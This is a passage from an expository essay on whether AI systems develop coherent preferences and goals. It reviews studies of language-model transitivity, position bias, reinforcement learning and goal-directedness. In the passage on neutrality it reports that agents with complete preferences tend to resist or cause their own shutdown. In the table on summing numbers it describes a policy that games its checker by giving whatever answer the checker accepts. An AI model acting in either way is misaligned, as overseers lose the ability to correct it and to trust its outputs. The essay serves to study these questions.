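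Thorstad also questions whether neutrality is worth its drawbacks. Thornley proves that agents with complete preferences tend to prevent or cause their own shutdown, but only on the assumption that they don't care about having manipulated the shutdown button as such. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about people's wishes would care about manipulating the button once someone had asked it to stop, and that the request would also be evidence that continuing is dangerous. This is a good objection to treating shutdown resistance as inevitable, but a weaker one to neutrality as a precaution, because the precaution is for systems that turn out not to care about people's wishes.

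### Absolute constraints

Mitchell Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes a different departure from expected utility, which is to train systems to obey absolute constraints that forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. Barrington argues that such systems would face no pressure to become expected value maximisers. A system whose constraints rule out even the smallest risk of some outcome violates continuity, as does the person who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar.

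An ordinary reward can't quite express an absolute constraint, because maximizing expected return means trading one outcome against another. With a penalty of 1,000 for the forbidden outcome and a gain of 1 for taking the risk, the best policy takes any risk below about one in a thousand. If no training task offers a risk that small, a policy that makes this trade and a policy with an absolute constraint both earn the highest return by refusing every time. Outcome training therefore doesn't favor either one, and they would behave differently only if offered a smaller risk or a larger gain.

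## How consistent language models are before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers mostly test consistency in finished language models, which have gone through several kinds of training. A high score might come from reinforcement learning, an earlier stage of training, the size of the network or the wording of the questions. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing what the test measures and how else the models being compared differ.

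### Ways to score consistency

The simplest consistency score is the share of three-option groups in which a model's choices form a cycle. An experimenter offers the model every pair from a set of options, then checks each group of three. Ten options make 120 such groups. A model that chose at random from each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of them, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. A cycle rate of 20% is therefore close to chance.

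Models sample their answers, so a single cycle may be luck. Experimenters repeat each question many times and check the rates against one of three standards:

- **Weak:** if the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time.
- **Mixture:** the rates must be ones that a chooser could produce by drawing a consistent ranking at random each time and following it.
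- **Strong:** if the model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it does either of those. A chooser that gives each option a fixed score, adds the same kind of random noise to each and takes the higher one always meets this standard.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Mixture | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | passes | passes | passes |
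| 90% | 90% | 60% | passes | fails | fails |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | passes | fails |

The last row is the company board with three directors. Under the mixture standard, a chooser that ranks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must hold both rankings at once at least 80% of the time, so it must pick A over C at least that often. The middle row fails this requirement.

Another way to score consistency is to fit a utility function to some of a model's choices and count how many of the remaining choices the function predicts. If the model chooses Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam, the fitted function predicts that it will choose Cardiff over Amsterdam. This held-out accuracy depends heavily on the options, because almost any model will score high on a set full of easy pairs, such as a free coffee against a broken leg.

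Economists use a different test for purchases. Suppose a shopper takes 10 coins to market on two days:

| | Apple price | Orange price | Basket bought | Cost of basket | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | 10 | 8 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had 2 coins left, so buying Monday's basket reveals a preference for it. Tuesday's choice reveals the opposite preference. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function in which more is always better explains every purchase.

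Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly a record fails GARP. It is the largest fraction of each budget that an observer can treat as the shopper's spending limit without finding a contradiction. The shopper's index is 0.8, because the other basket costs 8 of the 10 coins. This means, roughly, that the shopper wastes a fifth of the money. A record that passes GARP scores 1.

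*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that the index can be 1 even when a shopper's choices contradict each other. Suppose apples and oranges each cost 1 coin on Monday, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 8 oranges for 10 coins. On Tuesday apples cost 2 coins, and the shopper buys 8 apples and 2 oranges for 18 coins, although Monday's basket would have cost only 12. Tuesday's basket would have cost exactly 10 coins on Monday, so the two choices contradict each other. But if the observer counts even slightly less than the whole budget, Tuesday's basket is no longer affordable on Monday and the contradiction disappears, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties between a basket's cost and the budget have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices at random and the shopper spends the whole budget.

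Language models can score very high on this test. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four areas, including choices about risk and food, and scored higher than human subjects in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets, so the model had few opportunities to contradict itself.

### Model size

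The best-known claim about scale is that models appear to form more coherent values as they become more capable, which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering*. They gave models many forced choices and fitted a utility function in which the appeal of each option varies randomly around an average. On its face, their result supports the old argument that capable systems end up with coherent preferences.

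Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested earlier claims of coherence by systematically varying the forced choices. A coherent chooser should respond sensibly when one quantity changes. For example, a model that would give up a sum of money to save 10 lives should also give it up to save 20. They conclude that the earlier claims may have been overstated. A utility function can fit one set of questions well and still fail on close variations, so their result limits how far the earlier finding extends but does not show that it was wrong about the questions it covered.

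Even if coherence does rise with model size, the trend wouldn't show why, because developers usually also train larger models on more data and tune them differently.

### Stable rankings and strong position bias

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how consistent twelve models are when they answer without thinking first. Seven were open-weight models, whose internal scores anyone can read, and five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model had to choose, in a single token, between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk).

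Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity by taking triples where the model preferred A to B and B to C, or the reverse of both, and counting how often its choice between A and C fit the other two. Random choices would score 0.5 on average. The open-weight models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. Buchanan and Foster give the same range for all twelve models, but their own results include one exception, Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 0.857. They estimated Haiku's preferences by asking it each question 25 times, because Anthropic doesn't expose the model's internal scores, so some of its apparent cycles may be sampling error on close calls.

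The models did much worse when both options were the same portfolio, where an unbiased chooser would pick each label half the time. Nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one label, with Qwen3-14B at 99.95%. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58% to 42%.

Buchanan and Foster removed the position bias before computing the transitivity scores, so the scores don't reflect it. They showed each pair in both orders and took half the difference in log-odds. For example, if a model's log-odds favour portfolio X by 3 when X comes first and portfolio Y by 1 when Y comes first, the corrected figure is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 in favour of X. But the model usually chooses whichever portfolio comes first, picking X 95% of the time when X is first and Y 73% of the time when Y is first.

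A trader who controls the order could exploit such a model by offering Y for X with Y listed first, then X for Y with X listed first, and charging a small fee each time. The record corrected for order would show no cycle. Buchanan and Foster correctly argue that the bias costs nothing when two portfolios are identical, but they also say that presentation can change choices near indifference, where a money pump with small fees also works.

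They also tested whether adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changed the odds between those two. In their score, 1 means the odds stay the same, 0.92 corresponds to a change by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.32 to a factor of about 5. Their results allow a rough comparison between smaller and larger models from the same developer:

| Models | Transitivity, smaller | Transitivity, larger | Third-option score, smaller | Third-option score, larger |
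|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 | 0.983 | 0.644 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 | 1.000 | 0.498 | 0.503 |

Larger models rank portfolios a little more consistently than smaller ones, but adding a useless third option usually shifts their odds between the other two more. Part of this larger shift comes from how the score works, because a model with firmer preferences turns the same small change in value into a larger change in odds. Among the seven open-weight models, the third-option score falls as firmness rises, with one exception. Whether models become more coherent with scale therefore depends on which axiom is tested, and these figures don't show that larger models are less coherent.

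### Base models and chat models

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model with further training, usually on a mixture of worked examples and feedback based on human judgements. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) compared five base models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with the five chat or "instruct" versions built from them.

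Each model chose between gambles from five sets. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. The psychologist Amos Tversky used such gambles in the 1960s to produce cycles in people's choices. Neighbouring gambles have similar chances, so people tend to choose the larger prize, but when they compare the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances is obvious and they tend to choose the safer one.

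Song and colleagues gave the models every pair of gambles in both orders and in six formats, with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. They ran 600 tests, checking each combination of model, gamble set and format against the weak and mixture standards. They counted a violation when an unrestricted statistical model explained the choices at least 3.16 times better than the transitive one.

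There were only 11 violations, one of the weak standard and ten of the mixture standard. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. Song and colleagues suggest that tuning for helpfulness and following instructions may have disturbed the models' choices.

This is weak evidence that tuning creates cycles. Most of the violations come from one small model, and a base model can pass without having any preferences about the gambles. For example, a model that always took the first gamble listed would have a rate of 50% for every pair, because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders. Choosing by rankings drawn at random gives the same rates, so this model would easily meet the mixture standard. The base models' choices fit that standard best, as one would expect if many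 of their rates were near 50%, although a model with real preferences could fit it too.

The prompts also differed between the base and tuned models, because chat prompts include markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The comparison covers all the training between the base model and the chat model, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of training on worked examples.

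### Thinking before choosing

A model that must answer in a single token can't write out its reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and measured the share of decisions that satisfied these axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored consistently higher than models that didn't, across families and sizes.

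The likely reason is that thinking models calculate expected values. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, a thinking model works out that the gamble is worth $10 on average and takes it. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal. A model that always takes the higher expected value satisfies all four axioms for gambles over money. It may still lack a single standard for comparing jokes or moral claims, where arithmetic doesn't provide one.

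Ajayi and colleagues provide some evidence that thinking helps outside arithmetic. They used forced choices from research on models' values and also found that models with time to reason were less incoherent than models with thinking disabled.

Thinking didn't remove every departure from expected utility. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with an unknown mixture of winning and losing outcomes, and it strongly preferred the known chance. This ambiguity aversion violates subjective expected utility, though Andrews notes that some people consider it reasonable for a system facing real uncertainty.

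A model can also choose consistently within one prompt without having stable preferences across prompts. When Tak and colleagues prompted models to feel mild fear, the models refused every gamble, but their compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. Their choices were therefore fairly coherent under each prompt, but their attitudes to risk differed greatly between prompts.

Tak and colleagues say that models without thinking often fail even basic requirements of rationality, whereas Buchanan and Foster found that such models have almost perfectly transitive preferences. The tests differ enough to explain the disagreement. Buchanan and Foster varied only two numbers per option and removed position bias before scoring, while Tak and colleagues tested four axioms with a broader set of questions.

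*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, which seems to point the other way, but it uses "incoherent" in a different sense. It defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which changes from attempt to attempt, rather than from bias, which is the same on every attempt.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 8 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 9 half the time and 11 the other half has a squared error of 1, all of it variance, so its incoherence is 1. Incoherence can therefore rise while total error falls.

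Critics of the study object that variance is a different property from inconsistent preferences. A policy that always takes A over B, B over C and C over A has no variance, so it would score 0 on this measure even though a trader could exploit the cycle to take all its money. An agent that is exactly indifferent between two options and picks at random satisfies every axiom of rational choice, but its choices vary. The effect of longer reasoning is also hard to separate from the effect of difficulty, because models tend to reason for longer on harder questions. The finding matters for predicting whether a model's failures will look like accidents or like persistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes preferences less coherent.

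### One ranking or several

When a model's choices form cycles, the usual explanation is that the model has a single ranking and applies it noisily. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. They gave each model every pair of items within each of four sets of 50, in both orders and four wordings. Two sets had right answers, because the models compared the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The other two asked which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit.

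Chawla and colleagues used the strong standard because every chooser with one score per item and independent noise must meet it. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large to be explained by noise around a single ranking. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained within a single wording and order, so they weren't just position bias.

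Their alternative is a mixture in which the model draws one of up to five consistent rankings for each answer and follows it with some noise. They measured how evenly the choices are spread over the rankings with an effective number, which is 1 if the model always uses the same ranking and 5 if it uses five equally often. For the car dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

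To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. It improved predictions little or not at all on jokes and city populations, even though the fitted mixtures had several rankings for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations. So the effective number is not a reliable count of how many sets of values a model has. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so effective numbers near 5 are the least certain.

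The rankings can also come from factual errors that a model makes only some of the time. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in rankings that together account for 41% of its answers, but 41st in the ranking it used most. Chawla and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a model with several rankings from one with noise that affects related comparisons in the same way.

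A model that draws a new ranking for each answer can still be exploited, even though every ranking is consistent. If half its rankings put A above B and half put B above A, it will sometimes pay a coin to swap A for B and later pay another to swap back. Only a model that kept the same ranking throughout a series of trades would avoid such losses.

DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have the two highest effective numbers on the car dilemmas. Both were built for step-by-step reasoning, which developers usually train with outcome rewards. This fits the expectation that rewards for correct answers mostly don't change choices that have no correct answer. It doesn't show that such training increases the number of rankings, because the seven models differ in many other ways.

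### The same model before and after

The comparisons so far each mix reinforcement learning with something else:

| Comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|
| Larger and smaller models (Mazeika and colleagues) | Network size, training data and usually later tuning |
| Base and chat versions (Song and colleagues) | Training on worked examples, and the prompt format |
| Thinking and non-thinking models (Tak and colleagues) | Computation before answering and, between models, all of their training |
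| Thinking on and off in one model (Ajayi and colleagues) | Computation before answering, with no change in training |

One could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, although they tested forecasts, not preferences. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 52,000 open-ended questions about news events, then on 2,000 yes-or-no questions. For each open-ended question, the model gave an answer and the probability q that it was right. A right answer earned credit for being right plus 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earned −q².

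If the answer's real chance of being right is r, the average of this bonus is

r × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − r) × q² = 2rq − q²

which is highest at q = r. The reward therefore favours honest probabilities. It scores each question separately, however, and never compares the answers to related ones.

Chandak and colleagues then ran ten checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which compare a model's forecasts on related questions. For example, a model might say that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely. Its squared errors then add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Forecasting 50% for both would have reduced the total to 0.50 in either case. The checks measure the size of such guaranteed improvements. The scores below average them over many sets of questions, and lower scores are better.

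| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" fits the chances of A and of B | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| An event is at least as likely as anything that implies it | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Average over all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Nine of the ten scores improved, and the average violation fell by 15%, but violations on opposites grew by 46%. Chandak and colleagues also report another measure of the same violations, on which the average improvement was only 4%.

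The general improvement in consistency makes sense even though nobody rewarded it. An inconsistent set of forecasts always scores worse than some consistent set, so a model trained on all the questions in the set loses reward by being inconsistent. This pressure is only partial, as the results for opposites show. One possible explanation for those results is that training made the model less confident overall, because most of its open-ended guesses were wrong. If it lowers both "rain" and "no rain" from 55% to 35%, their sum goes from 110% to 70%, which is further from 100%. Lower probabilities would also shrink many of the gaps in the other checks, which compare one probability with another. This explanation needs testing, for instance by checking whether the sums for opposites fell below 100%.

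Qwen3-8B had already received reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures the effect of further reinforcement learning on a new task. Chandak and colleagues also trained Llama and Gemma models that had received none, but they reported consistency results only for Qwen.

None of the preference studies above compares checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. A developer could easily run this experiment by saving a copy of a model after its training on worked examples and several more during reinforcement learning, then giving all of them the same choices, in both orders and several wordings, with thinking on and off. Some choices should resemble tasks that the reward covered and others should not. If training removes only the inconsistencies that reduce reward, preference cycles should decline mainly in the choices that resemble those tasks. They might even increase in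 the other choices, much as the smaller bargaining model went back to selling at a loss when its reward didn't penalise doing so.

### Training on the axioms themselves

A developer who wants consistent choices needn't wait for outcome rewards to produce them. Andrews proposes generating artificial choice problems, collecting a model's answers and penalising it for violating the axioms. No one has to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on how the model's answers fit together. He describes three versions:

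- For probabilities, the penalty is the profit that a bettor could guarantee. If a model gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, a bettor can sell it two tickets for 0.30 each, one that pays 0.50 if it rains and one that pays 0.50 if it doesn't. The bettor collects 0.60 and pays out 0.50, for a sure profit of 0.10 on a total stake of 1.
- For purchases, it is 1 minus the efficiency index, so the shopper who bought the dearer fruit would be penalised 0.2.
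- For investments that pay different amounts in different circumstances, a similar index measures how far the choices are from fitting one set of beliefs and one utility function together.

The advantage of starting from theorems is that they can show a test is complete. Afriat's theorem says that purchases that pass GARP fit some utility function, so no further test of the same purchases could reveal an inconsistency. Separate checks lack this guarantee. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove violations of one check at a time. The forecasts became more consistent on that check but not reliably on the others, and they did not become more accurate.

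The guarantee covers only the answers the developer collected. Andrews suggests having another model propose new problems based on where the first one failed. This would look for inconsistencies as a trader would, before they cause losses in an ordinary task. He also suggests describing each problem in several ways and counting contradictions between the descriptions. He reports no training run, so it is unknown how well a model trained this way would do on unfamiliar choices.

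Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each towards a utility function with a different attitude to risk. They adjusted each version until the gap between its scores for two portfolios matched the gap that its function implied. Given a choice between a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% and a 14% return with a standard deviation of 45%, a nearly risk-neutral investor would take the riskier portfolio, and the more cautious investor would take the safer one. Both versions closely matched their targets on portfolios absent from training.

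Both versions also treated identical portfolios almost equally, scoring about 0.99 where 1 is perfect, up from 0.84. The training had several components, so the improvement may not come from the utility function alone. The nearly risk-neutral version's transitivity score rose from 0.994 to 1.000 and its third-option score from 0.920 to 0.948, while the cautious version's scores fell to 0.958 and 0.800. This training supplied a target for every pair, so it is much more direct than either an outcome reward or Andrews's penalty.

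Andrews stresses that his penalties can't replace other training, because a perfectly consistent model may have terrible aims. Its aims may also be trivial. A model that always spends its whole budget on the first good in the list satisfies GARP, since it maximises the amount of that good, and it would incur no penalty.

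## Whether consistent preferences make a system goal-directed

A policy could have fully coherent preferences and still not pursue any goal. Rohin Shah's argument for this starts by showing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. He claims only that we can't infer goals from intelligence and the coherence axioms alone, not that AI systems will lack goals.

### A utility function for twitching

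For any policy, Shah defines a utility function that gives 1 at each step if the agent does what that policy would do given everything the agent has observed and done so far, and 0 otherwise. The original policy gets 1 at every step, and any policy that behaves differently gets 0 at least once, so the original policy maximises expected utility.

A robot that only twitches might jerk left, right, left in a run of three steps. Under a utility function that gives this sequence 3 points and each of the other seven possible sequences at most 2, the robot is an expected-utility maximiser, even though it doesn't gather anything or work around obstacles. A trader can't money-pump it either, because it never trades.

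The construction fails in some environments. Suppose jerking right at the first step would knock the robot against a charger and let it run for ten steps. It would miss the first point but could collect the other nine, so its actual twitches would no longer earn the most. Giving no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives other ways to interpret the robot as coherent. It might prefer the exact course of events that is occurring, including its twitches, or it might be indifferent between all outcomes. None of these utility functions helps predict the next twitch, and Bales makes the same complaint about utility functions in general.

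Shah thinks such a system could even be intelligent in principle. It might accurately predict how the world would respond to each of its actions but not use the predictions when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build one. He also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and that a system that stores a utility function and computes with it would usually be goal-directed, because a stored function has to be fairly simple. But these are expectations about what people will build and how those machines will work, and they don't follow from the axioms.

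### Restricting what utility can depend on

An obvious reply is to rule out such strange utility functions, for example by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. If utility can depend on the whole trip, the traveller who pays for taxis in a circle between three cities may simply enjoy the ride. In Grace's everyday version, an airline sells someone a flight to Paris and then a flight home, and nobody thinks the airline has pumped money out of them. But if utility depends only on which city the traveller is in and how much money is left, the choices are harder to explain. Three rides at $50 each end in the starting city with $150 less, so the choices fit a utility function only if the traveller would rather have less money.

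Shah answers that this restriction is an extra assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, including whole histories as well as momentary states. The restriction also excludes reasonable goals. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be missing or false.

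Ngo also points out that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back older and perhaps sunburnt. Someone has to decide that the city and the money count while the sunburn doesn't. The theorem leaves that decision open, yet whether the traveller's preferences count as inconsistent depends mostly on it. Even after that decision, an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself.

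Another restriction is simplicity. Ronny Fernandez, in a reply to Shah, proposed calling a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. A short computer program could predict the twitching robot by printing its twitches. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every movement the robot could make, and picked the movement whose consequences matched a stored description would be longer and predict nothing more. With a chess program, however, even someone who had the source code would usually predict its moves better by asking which move would win than by working through the code by hand.

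Shah objected that Fernandez's proposal makes goals depend on the observer's ignorance. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, and they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. The objection works against the version that relies on what a particular person finds convenient. It is weaker against the shortest-program version, which is based on accurate prediction and doesn't depend on the observer, apart from a fixed allowance for the programming language. But that version is hard to use, because finding the shortest program that predicts a system requires knowing how the system behaves in many situations, and someone who knew that could look for dangerous behaviour directly.

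### Pressure on a system that already has goals

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks Shah's argument addresses the wrong question. The argument shows that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, whereas a prediction about AI only needs coherence to make some behaviours more likely than others.

Her main argument is that behaviour can look coherent when the system producing it is not. She describes an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for giving up everything but the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. An observer could call this coherent by saying that the assistant likes agreeing to things, or likes costs with a larger sum of prime factors. But if the assistant has internal preferences for a membership, for a better membership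 and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own preferences. It therefore has a reason to change, and anyone who can change it has a reason to do so.

Grace expects an agent's preferences to change little when they become consistent. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes as worth fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. It will pursue the same things as before, but more forcefully, because its choices will conflict less often.

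She describes a case where this pressure is absent. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days doesn't contradict itself, because it can treat a red ball on Tuesday as a different good from a red ball on another day. Its owner may still have a reason to correct it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have. This correction comes from outside the agent, as it does in outcome training.

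Shah largely agreed with her. He thinks that if an agent cares about fairly simple things, coherence arguments explain why it would come to pursue them more systematically. He disputes the earlier inference from being intelligent to caring about anything. He doubted, for example, that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could accurately be described as caring about things. Both think coherence may strengthen goals that a system already has, and neither claims to know by how much.

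### Whether coherence is well defined for real systems

Ngo's objection to Grace is more basic. She needs preferences that are distinct from behaviour, because otherwise Shah's construction applies again. But she suggests that an inner preference would be something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is a description of behaviour. He thinks nobody yet knows what her claim about inner coherence means, not that it is false.

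Ngo compares expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are related to real health. Doctors could perhaps use them to decide whom to treat first. But an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or tissue. Ngo thinks people make a similar mistake when they reason about the design of AI systems in terms of utilities.

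The axioms are also awkward to apply to observed behaviour, because they concern preferences held at a single moment over options with stated probabilities, whereas an observer sees a series of choices made under the system's own beliefs. Unless something limits those beliefs, some set of them, however odd, will always make the choices consistent with the axioms.

Part of this difficulty is smaller for a neural network than for a person, because an experimenter can return a language model to exactly the same state as often as necessary, change one word, and see what it does. Shah grants that if an observer knows what a system would do in situations that never arise, the claim that it maximises expected utility is no longer empty. Tests that offer a language model every pair in a set, in both orders, are a rough version of this. The observer still has to decide what counts as the same option,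 and the tests don't identify anything inside the network that deserves to be called a preference, so Ngo's objection on that point stands.

### Whether the reward supplies the missing restriction

Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that knowing which goals, if any, an AI system is likely to develop can matter more than having a formal model of its decisions. For a policy trained on outcomes, the reward is an obvious place to look for them. It is an often very simple utility function over trajectories that someone wrote down before training.

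A right-or-wrong checker also settles which differences between outcomes should count. One suggestion in the debate over Shah's argument was to treat two trajectories as the same outcome if nobody who designs or selects systems would ever care about the difference. The checker groups trajectories in this way. For the problem of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 20, every solution that ends in 210 is one outcome and every other solution is another. Any utility function over these two outcomes must assign the same value to two patterns of twitches that end in the same answer.

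Defenders of the coherence argument can therefore say that Shah's strange preferences don't matter in practice, because training on outcome rewards would penalize them. This is true when those preferences lower the return. For example, a policy that twitches and never answers the question earns no reward, so training rules out Shah's robot.

But this restriction applies to the trainer's criterion. Several policies with quite different aims, or none, can satisfy the same criterion. Suppose three policies learn to add up the numbers from 1 to n, where n is never above 20 in training:

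| Policy | In training | The list runs to 10,000, with room for only a short answer | The stored answer is wrongly 211, and the policy can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the numbers one at a time | Always right | Runs out of room | Answers 210 |
| Uses whatever method gives the true total | Always right | Switches to the formula n(n + 1)/2 | Answers 210 |
| Gives whatever answer the checker will accept | Always right | Switches to the formula | Answers 211 |

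All three policies earn the full return in training, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. The one that adds step by step has a habit. The other two are goal-directed, because they change their method when another works better, but they have different goals. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's training reward didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, and the agent kept heading for the end instead of the coin. Turner's warning against treating a reward function as the trained agent's own utility function applies here.

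Training can better separate habits from goals if the tasks vary. If the training tasks included the long lists, the habit would lose reward and the two policies that change their method would not. Pressure from varied tasks is a better reason to expect goal-directed policies than any of the axioms. Shah gave this argument some weight. In his original posts, he doubted that reinforcement learning on large networks would lead to very capable systems. He later thought it had a better chance, which made him expect powerful systems to be goal-directed, but he added that it still wasn't clear that such training produces goals.

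It is harder to distinguish a policy whose goal is the true total from one whose goal is the checker's approval. This requires tasks where the checker is wrong, and on those tasks the training algorithm rewards the policy that seeks approval.

The return also counts only what happens before the trajectory ends, so even if a policy's goal matched the return exactly, it would be a goal about the current task. Such a policy would have a reason to gather money or computing power only if they helped before the trajectory ended. The reward does not rule out a broader goal, though, if pursuing it produces the same behaviour during training.

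### Rankings that don't act as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether a coherent ranking of outcomes motivates a language model. They used seven models, among them DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. First they had each model choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. Three concerned saving the lives of people of various religions, people of various nationalities, or animals of various species, and the fourth contained political policies. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each domain. Its held-out accuracy averaged 94.4%, and was 88.9% in the worst of the 28 cases. (Many outcomes combined a group with a number of lives, so some of the pairs were probably easy.)

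Then they offered the outcomes as prizes. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models, which weren't told about the prizes, saw each pair in both orders and judged which piece was better.

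A prize that worked as an incentive would make the preferred side win more than half the time. Zhou and Ackerman ran further comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse on demand and that the judges would notice:

| Difference between the two prompts | Side counted as winning | Share of wins | Model and task combinations with a clear gain, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize from the top or bottom of the model's ranking | Top | 51.2% | 0 |
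| With or without a plea to do excellent work | With | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 10 |
| A harmful cause or no prize at all | Harmful | 40.5% | Not applicable |

The result in the first row could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. A wider gap in utility between the two prizes didn't help. Even a promise to save 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task. The plea lengthened incident reports by about 66 words on average, while a preferred prize added fewer than two.

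This is good evidence that a policy can have a coherent ranking without being motivated by it, because the same judges easily detected other changes. Outcome training would also lead one to expect this result. If the reward depends only on an essay's quality, training gives the policy no reason to write a worse essay when the prompt promises to fund something it ranks low. The harmful causes are the exception, but Zhou and Ackerman chose ones that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

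The experiment provides less evidence about decisions in which ranking outcomes is the task itself. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An AI agent dividing a budget between causes might well follow its ranking. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. Their result supports this for writing quality, but much less for choices about who gets help. They didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost, and they allow that goal-like behaviour could appear in other settings.

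### Measuring goal-directedness directly

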